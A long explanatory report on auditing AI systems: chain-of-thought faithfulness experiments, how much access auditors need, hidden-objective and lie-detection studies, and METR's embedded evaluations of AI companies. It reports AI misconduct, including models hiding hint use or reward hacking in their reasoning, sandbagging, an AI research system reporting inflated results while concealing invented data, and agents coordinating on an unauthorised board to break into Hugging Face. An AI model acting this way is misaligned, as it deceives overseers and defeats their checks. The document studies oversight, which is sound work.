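Willison objected to OpenAI's policy as a developer who wanted to know how a model had handled a complicated prompt. He thought hiding key details was a big step backwards. A developer who sees where the reasoning went wrong can correct the prompt instead of guessing. Google similarly advises customers to study the summaries when an answer isn't what they expected.

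An auditor has a stronger claim than an ordinary user to see a model's raw reasoning. She may need only one chain of thought to investigate a memo, whereas a rival trying to distill the model needs thousands and the freedom to train on them. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor who reads a few examples under a protective order. AI companies already let some outside evaluators read raw reasoning.

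Besides the company's secret, a chain of thought about the drug company's patient could contain her name and symptoms, and might spell out the weakness the lawyer was worried about. A provider that gave it to an auditor without asking the lawyer could expose material she was entitled to withhold. She would also find it hard to object to particular passages, because she couldn't read them.

### The hint experiment

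All of this matters only if the text is informative. The best-known test of that is an experiment that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, which Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes and extends. It works like this:

1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
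3. If the model now switches to C, they infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-led answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. It was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily complete. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them, but their reasoning generally mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

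Those models are now old. In March 2026 Young reported results for 12 newer and older models that anyone could download and whose raw reasoning anyone could read. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and a supposedly stolen answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

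Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8 per cent, where Chen and colleagues had got 39 per cent. He warns that his more explicit hints may have raised the rate, so the difference does not show that reasoning text has become far more reliable since 2025.

The measured rate also depends on how the texts are marked. When Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. When he searched for telltale phrases first and then asked a panel of other models about the rest, the rate for the same answers was 82.6 per cent. For one Qwen model, the two methods gave 68 and 99 per cent. A chain of thought can mention the professor but justify his answer on other grounds. A phrase search would count that mention, but a judge looking for dependence might not. A bare mention might be enough for an auditor, because she would know what to investigate.

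Chance may explain some of the missing mentions. If rewording a question changes 5 per cent of answers regardless of the hint, and a third of those change to the hinted option, then about 100 of the 5,976 attempts for each kind of hint would switch to that option by chance. This would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key, which changed 3,232 answers. It could matter more for the claim about a previous answer, which changed only 650 answers and had the lowest faithfulness rate, 35.5 per cent.

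The faithfulness rate determines how much an auditor can trust a chain of thought in which she finds nothing wrong. Suppose an improper influence shaped one answer in ten, and the reasoning never mentions an influence that wasn't there. With a faithfulness rate of 25 per cent, finding nothing wrong would lower the chance of improper influence only from 10 to 7.7 per cent. With a rate of 90 per cent, the chance would fall to 1.1 per cent. A chain of thought that does mention the stolen answer key is useful evidence at either rate.

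### What the reasoning adds

A chain of thought with a low faithfulness rate can still be useful to an auditor, because the alternative may be to read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model gave a wrong answer that matched a hint, searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of hint-led answers |
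|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The words appeared in the reasoning in 88 per cent of cases, but in the answers in only about a third. With GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, they appeared in 93 per cent of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 answers.

The real gap is probably smaller. Young's search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in several pages of reasoning without referring to the hint. Such accidental matches are less likely in short answers. Even so, it would take a great many of them to explain the whole difference.

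The review tool that LinkedIn used writes a reason for accepting or rejecting each document, but that reason is part of the tool's output. Young's results suggest that such explanations can leave out an influence that the raw reasoning would show.

An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails, which an auditor can examine without seeing the agent's reasoning. Sometimes the actions alone reveal a problem, as when an agent emails a client's file to a stranger. But if an agent deletes a failing software test, it may have been removing an outdated test or hiding a fault, and its reasoning could help an auditor decide which.

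*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that keeping reasoning readable is worth the effort only if readers do materially better with it than with actions alone. Earlier experiments suggest they often do. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Arnav and colleagues found in *CoT Red-Handed* (2025) that it also helped detect subtle sabotage, but that plausible excuses in the reasoning sometimes misled the reader when the sabotage was more obvious. Their best method scored the reasoning and the actions separately and combined the scores, which seems sensible for human auditors too.

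Reasoning text can also expose a bad argument for a correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses difficult physics questions to study reasoning errors that checking only the final answers would miss. Such an error does little harm if the user needs only that one answer, but it matters more if a company plans to use the same method on a thousand other cases, where it may give wrong answers.

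Training a model on how its reasoning looks can make the reasoning less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a different kind of training can restore much of what was lost. An auditor therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured on one version of a model will hold for the next.

### Does a summary keep what matters?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns raw reasoning, which most auditors can't get. Few studies compare it directly with summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found about five times as much hidden reasoning as summary text for the Claude models it examined.

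A good summary might drop only repetition and arithmetic, so length alone doesn't show what a summary omits. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an auditor may need a detail that isn't a key idea in the argument. In Young's tests, the typical chain of thought ran from about 800 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model. A remark such as "the professor says C, so I'll go with that" takes up only about a dozen tokens, and the summarising model might reasonably leave it out while keeping the reasoning about chemistry.

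Researchers could measure this with the models Young used by having another model summarise each chain of thought and counting how many summaries still mention the hint. If 88 per cent of the raw texts mention the hint and the summaries keep half of those mentions, a reader of summaries would find it in 44 per cent of cases, which is not much more than the 33 per cent for answers alone. The companies could run the same test on their own summaries and publish the result without releasing any raw reasoning.

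### Could a court order disclosure?

No widely known court order requires an AI company to disclose a model's hidden reasoning, although one could easily go unnoticed in a docket entry. The orders against OpenAI concerned users' conversations, and those in Concord concerned prompts and Claude's answers. A litigant might argue that the phrase "output log data" in the 2025 order against OpenAI includes reasoning, since OpenAI bills reasoning as output. OpenAI could reply that it never delivers the raw text to anyone.

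A company would probably claim the text as a trade secret. After Pickett and Dun & Bradstreet, that claim might be more likely to limit who could read the text than to keep everyone from reading it. A judge could inspect it privately, or allow only experts who don't work for a rival to see it.

The request might have to involve both the user and the provider. If Anthropic had deleted its copy, the signature in a customer's files might be the only copy left, and only Anthropic could decrypt it. A customer who keeps transcripts for a possible lawsuit should save the signatures too, even though they look like gibberish. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could still decrypt them several years later.

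## How much access does an auditor need to find a fault?

An auditor who wants to know how often an AI system goes wrong mainly needs to test it many times. Looking inside the system helps more when somebody may have falsified its answers or trained it to hide something. Most of the evidence comes from audits of models, but two experiments compared reviewers who saw only finished AI work with reviewers who saw a record of how the AI produced it. The record helped in both experiments, although in one of them a well-chosen part of it helped more than the whole.

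### The case against black-box audits

In early 2024, outside auditors of the most capable models could usually do little more than send questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure. She can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

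An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while answering). She can also retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. This information is the closest thing a model has to a process record.

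Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treated black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access gives direct evidence about the system and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, but they leave open how much an auditor loses when a company refuses deeper access.

### Trading access for questions

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured that loss by simulating audits. They trained small neural networks as the auditor's detectors and varied how much information about the target model each one received. At the lowest level of access, a detector received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence in the answer, and then the activations of its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the input and the answer.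 The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the detector, and ran each combination 64 times.

They plotted the results with level curves, which join combinations that produce equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. Suppose an auditor does as well with 1,000 queries and no access to hidden layers as with 100 queries and access to one layer. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so a company that wants to keep its layers private could offer her another 900 queries instead. If she couldn't do as well without the layer no matter how many queries she had, extra queries wouldn't make up for the lack of access.

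One of the simulated audits estimated the fairness gap of small classifiers, which is the difference between their average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. As long as the detector wasn't too small, more queries cut the average error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's answers can calculate the gap without knowing how the model reached them. ProPublica tested COMPAS in much the same way.

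Another audit looked for a developer who cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. For example, the auditor might submit the details of an applicant whom the model would reject and receive the result for a similar applicant whom it would accept.

Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure how many honest responses a detector would wrongly flag. That number depends on how suspicious a response has to look before the auditor acts.

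Detectors that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Seeing the model's raw confidence score added 0.08 on average. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the answer added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries hardly helped.

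An auditor who suspects this kind of cheating therefore can't make up for missing access by asking more questions. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.7. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, because the activations it handed over really came from the substitute input. A more determined developer might fake the activations too, although faking several layers consistently would be harder than swapping one answer.

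### Catching a model in a lie

For the last audit, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had received that instruction and judged the same statement correctly without it. The table gives the average AUROC.

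| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, and the best audits needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These results suggest a possible compromise in which the auditor sees only a single layer's activations, which would reveal much less than a copy of the model's weights.

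The averages hide large differences between models. Detectors given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator who based a general rule on tests of one model might require too much access for some models and too little for others.

The detectors were also much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not trained on. With all the transcripts and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. In one unfamiliar kind, a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing. When the detectors had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts of the familiar lie usually made them slightly worse on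 the unfamiliar ones.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. That is a serious weakness, because an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for. The score of 0.98 is evidence that activations contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that an auditor could rely on such a detector.

Drawing the curves also requires full access and the right answers, which a real auditor doesn't have. The curves could help a regulator set general rules, but an auditor can't use them to work out how much she is missing in a particular case.

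### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues also ran an experiment like these with human auditors, using a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries and read its replies, did not.

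One team's failure supports the case against black-box audits, but it is weak evidence. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which might have revealed the objective on its own. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

A larger experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave partly conflicting results. It replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that the audit could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at its behaviour.

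The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used another AI model to write varied passages and had the target continue them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than this tool. One meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued them.

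These results are consistent with those of the game that Marks and colleagues ran, because none of the tools gave the investigator the training data. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of activations. But extra access does little for an auditor who can't interpret what she sees. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

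### Research papers with and without the logs

The drug company's lawyer used an AI model to help with a memo, and someone checking the memo would want her prompts and drafts, not the model's activations. Experiments on access to models are therefore only a rough guide to this case. Studies of AI systems that do research and write papers about it are more comparable, because a reviewer can read the paper with or without a record of the work.

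Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, collected projects by two such systems and asked an AI auditor to look for four faults. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
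| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

One of their tests shows why the paper alone is so uninformative. They gave the systems data with a fifth of the labels wrong, so no honest method should have scored much above 80 per cent. One system reported 100 per cent in two runs. It tended to use a subset of the data or invent its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. A reader who didn't know about the wrong labels might have thought the method was excellent. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly warns that an AI reviewer with only the manuscript could not tell if all the reported results of a certain type of experiment were fabricated.

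With the full record, the auditor caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, 1,000 projects would produce 78 correct flags and 270 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. With the paper alone, about one in ten flags would be right, no better than flagging projects at random.

The experiment may also overstate the value of logs. Some faults were too rare in the original projects, so Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah planted them, and for leaked test data they altered the logs to match. Someone hiding a fault would try to keep it out of the logs. The experiment also added logs and code together, so it gives little evidence of how well an auditor would do with the code but not the logs.

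### Code review with and without the history

A programmer reviewing someone else's code change normally sees the changed lines and the rest of the code, but not how the author arrived at the change. But AI coding agents leave a detailed history of their messages, commands, failed tests and corrections. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether that history helps AI reviewers find problems.

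They collected 339 pieces of AI-written code and had a model compare the code with reference solutions that the reviewers never saw. The model listed 882 problems, and they counted how many the reviewers found. The last column covers 51 problems that explained why the code had failed its official tests.

| What the reviewer had besides the code | Problems found | Problems behind failed tests |
|---|---|---|
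| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full history | 25.9% | No figure |
| Only the messages | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| The full history, first turned into a list of questions | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The full history helped surprisingly little. Reviewers with access to it opened only about a tenth of the text, and they did slightly worse than reviewers without it when checking code by GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer of the two OpenAI models. The messages contained the original request and the agent's remarks, but not the commands or their results.

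One of those remarks shows how the history can help. An agent was adding a feature to a program that converts data, and it wrote that programmers' own conversion rules would still work. The reviewer tested this with a rule that should always produce 999, and got 1 instead. The remark gave the reviewer a claim to test, though it didn't prove that anything was wrong.

Reviewers who had only the code weren't told what it was supposed to do, so some of the other reviewers' advantage over them may come from knowing the task, which an auditor of a legal memo would usually know anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between the messages and the full history, since both included the request.

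Luo, Gao and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. But reviewers who made a list of questions wrote less than 3 per cent more comments than those with only the code, so the extra comments alone don't explain why they found more problems.

Reviewers without the history also found problems that the others missed. In one set of reviews, 28 problems came up only when reviewers had the code alone, 58 only when they had the list of questions, and 71 in both cases. Some of this difference is probably chance, since two reviews by the same method would also differ. But a reviewer who starts from the author's account may spend less time on things the author never considered, so it could be worth having someone examine the result before reading the record.

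The messages succeeded, but sharing them could compromise confidentiality because they contain plans and assumptions, which in a lawyer's chat are the parts most likely to count as opinion work product. The list of questions suggests an alternative, in which a special master reads the full record and passes on only questions such as "Did anyone check complaints from before 2020?" The experiment did not test that arrangement, because the reviewer who wrote the questions had read the whole history.

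### What human reviewers do with more information

Comparable experiments on people who check legal memos or expert reports seem to be scarce. Even in software, much of the evidence is about what reviewers say they want. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who valued information about where AI-written code had come from. But they said they put more weight on their own independent reasoning than on tests or explanations before approving a change. These answers are self-reported, and the paper leaves controlled experiments on such information to future research.

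The reasoning format people prefer may not be the one that best helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located the error 95.5 per cent of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7 per cent of the sound examples. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent of the sound examples.

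Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgments, so the exact figures are unreliable. The study is also a better test of layout than of disclosure. People located 60.0 per cent of errors in a format that gave the answer directly, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to plant an error where there is little reasoning.

Source documents may be more useful to a human checker than an account of the model's reasoning. In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64 per cent always opened both. Participants relied on these passages more than on the model's explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

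An auditor checking the drug company's memo might therefore learn more from the patient's complaint and the company's safety reports than from the lawyer's chat. But if the AI had chosen which reports the lawyer read, the auditor would also need the reports it left out.

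## What may outside evaluators of AI companies see and publish?

Some AI companies now let outside evaluators read internal data, test unreleased models and interview staff. The evaluators can publish their conclusions, but the company can usually remove confidential evidence from the report first. The public can then check only part of the evaluators' reasoning.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done some of the most extensive work of this kind. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

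### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, six people from METR became embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". They use company hardware and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

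Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

METR had recently accepted worse terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). An earlier agreement let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it.

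In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Some delays in publication are reasonable, though a delay with no end date would be much closer to a veto. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and publishing the details before OpenAI could fix them might have helped an attacker.

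METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept free tokens, which means free use of their models.

### How METR keeps secrets

Companies will share little with evaluators who leak, so METR has strict confidentiality rules for its staff. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", the most restricted. At that level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, what it can do and when METR is testing it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its maker as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the real names.

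New METR staff practise answering awkward questions, because even a truthful denial can reveal confidential information. If an employee says she has no access to three companies' new models but declines to comment on a fourth's, a listener can guess that she has access to the fourth's.

The rules also require staff to use only public information when they comment on AI companies outside official publications. This makes leaks less likely, but an evaluator who knows from confidential information that a company's public statement is misleading can't correct it in conversation or on social media. She has to wait for an official report, which the company may be able to redact.

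Companies have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, because each evaluator is one more organisation that could lose their secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its main assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become very fast and leave little time to find and fix dangerous faults.

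METR's evaluation of Anthropic took place between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

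METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3.

AP (2026) summarised this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Well-specified tasks have clear goals, and models may be improving more slowly at work where success is harder to define.

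The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9, and the last year would have brought almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The result depends on which models and methods the analyst chooses:

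| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's preferred analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

A sceptic could therefore choose an analysis that shows hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

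Access to unreleased models changed the estimate somewhat. An earlier calculation, published with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, gave about 1.7, and Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could have mistaken the change for a single jump.

The index can't show why progress sped up, since a company can also move faster by hiring people or buying computers. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called the guess substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Readers who want to check METR's estimate need to know much more about Anthropic's research than its benchmark scores.

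### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any other non-public information in the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

This reason is believable. Any rival would be interested in measurements of which training methods work best, or in where Anthropic expects to get stuck. This information could also speed up the race between AI companies, which is one of the dangers evaluators worry about.

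METR kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see the benchmark trend, for example, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers have to take this finding on trust, though it may be the most important one in the assessment for anyone deciding whether governments should slow AI down.

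The table serves much the same purpose as a privilege log and has the same weakness. METR says some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. In a lawsuit, the other side could at least ask a judge to read the original.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should avoid asking readers to trust their judgment as far as possible. She accepted that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but she wanted those scientists to see enough evidence to decide difficult scientific questions for themselves.

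She gave three reasons. AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share them privately. Scientists outside the companies could contribute if they knew more, and they have less to gain from going faster. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

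The November assessment falls well short of this aim, but a report that used only public evidence would have been worse. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted the existing ones as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress demand the full version, following the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

A less drastic option would be to let a second evaluator read the same confidential evidence and publish its own interpretation. If the two disagreed about the bottlenecks, readers would learn how much METR's conclusion depended on its own judgment. Anthropic would have to share its confidential evidence with one more organisation, but it wouldn't have to publish it.

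### Checking a company's own redactions

An evaluator with the full text can also check whether a company's redactions are honest. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR read them and considered whether Anthropic had labelled each redaction correctly, whether it was appropriate, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

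Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these passages contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic justified the fifth redaction on public safety grounds, and METR thought it should have mentioned operational security too. These corrections are small, but nobody could have made them from the redacted pages. California and New York also require large AI developers to justify their redactions, but neither state's law assigns an outside reader to check those justifications against the unredacted text.

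### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The way a company words its conclusions can also mislead readers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

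METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR is right about this. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but most readers would have thought the company was confident that the figure was below two, and perhaps well below. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. It's also hard to see how a rival could use Anthropic's doubts about its own figure, and the company did not stop those doubts from becoming public in November.

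The same data led to a more serious disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, writing, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

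METR had been harsher about the previous edition of the risk report, writing in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail they asked for. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

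### Fixed questions and open ones

Evaluators can publish more of their evidence when they investigate something narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR then published an outline of the questions a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings.

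METR's own investigation, published in August, was brief and limited to set questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

Investigating the incident was easier than assessing Anthropic's research because the incident was over and the agents had left evidence of what they did. An account of how they used a message board also reveals less about how to train a better model. But investigators working from set questions may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about.

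When auditors use AI, others may want to audit their work too. METR also kept part of its process record private, describing its methods in an appendix but not publishing its prompts or code. Cotra says limited capacity and the need to redact intellectual property make complete openness impossible. Someone who suspected that METR's analysis had missed a group of agents would have much the same difficulty as Shell had with the documents chosen for Naomi Oreskes.

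METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from spring 2026, was much broader. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and see non-public evidence about how well the companies controlled their AI agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. It grouped its six main findings by what the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

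The four companies shared this raw reasoning but kept control over publication. METR wrote a private report for each company, then needed that company's approval to use its non-public evidence in the public report. Requiring approval protects secrets more strongly than a right to redact, because evidence stays private by default and the company doesn't have to identify what it wants removed and ask.

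### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. He compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

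Money is another concern. The tokens METR accepts may be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a less direct connection to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits there is no proof.

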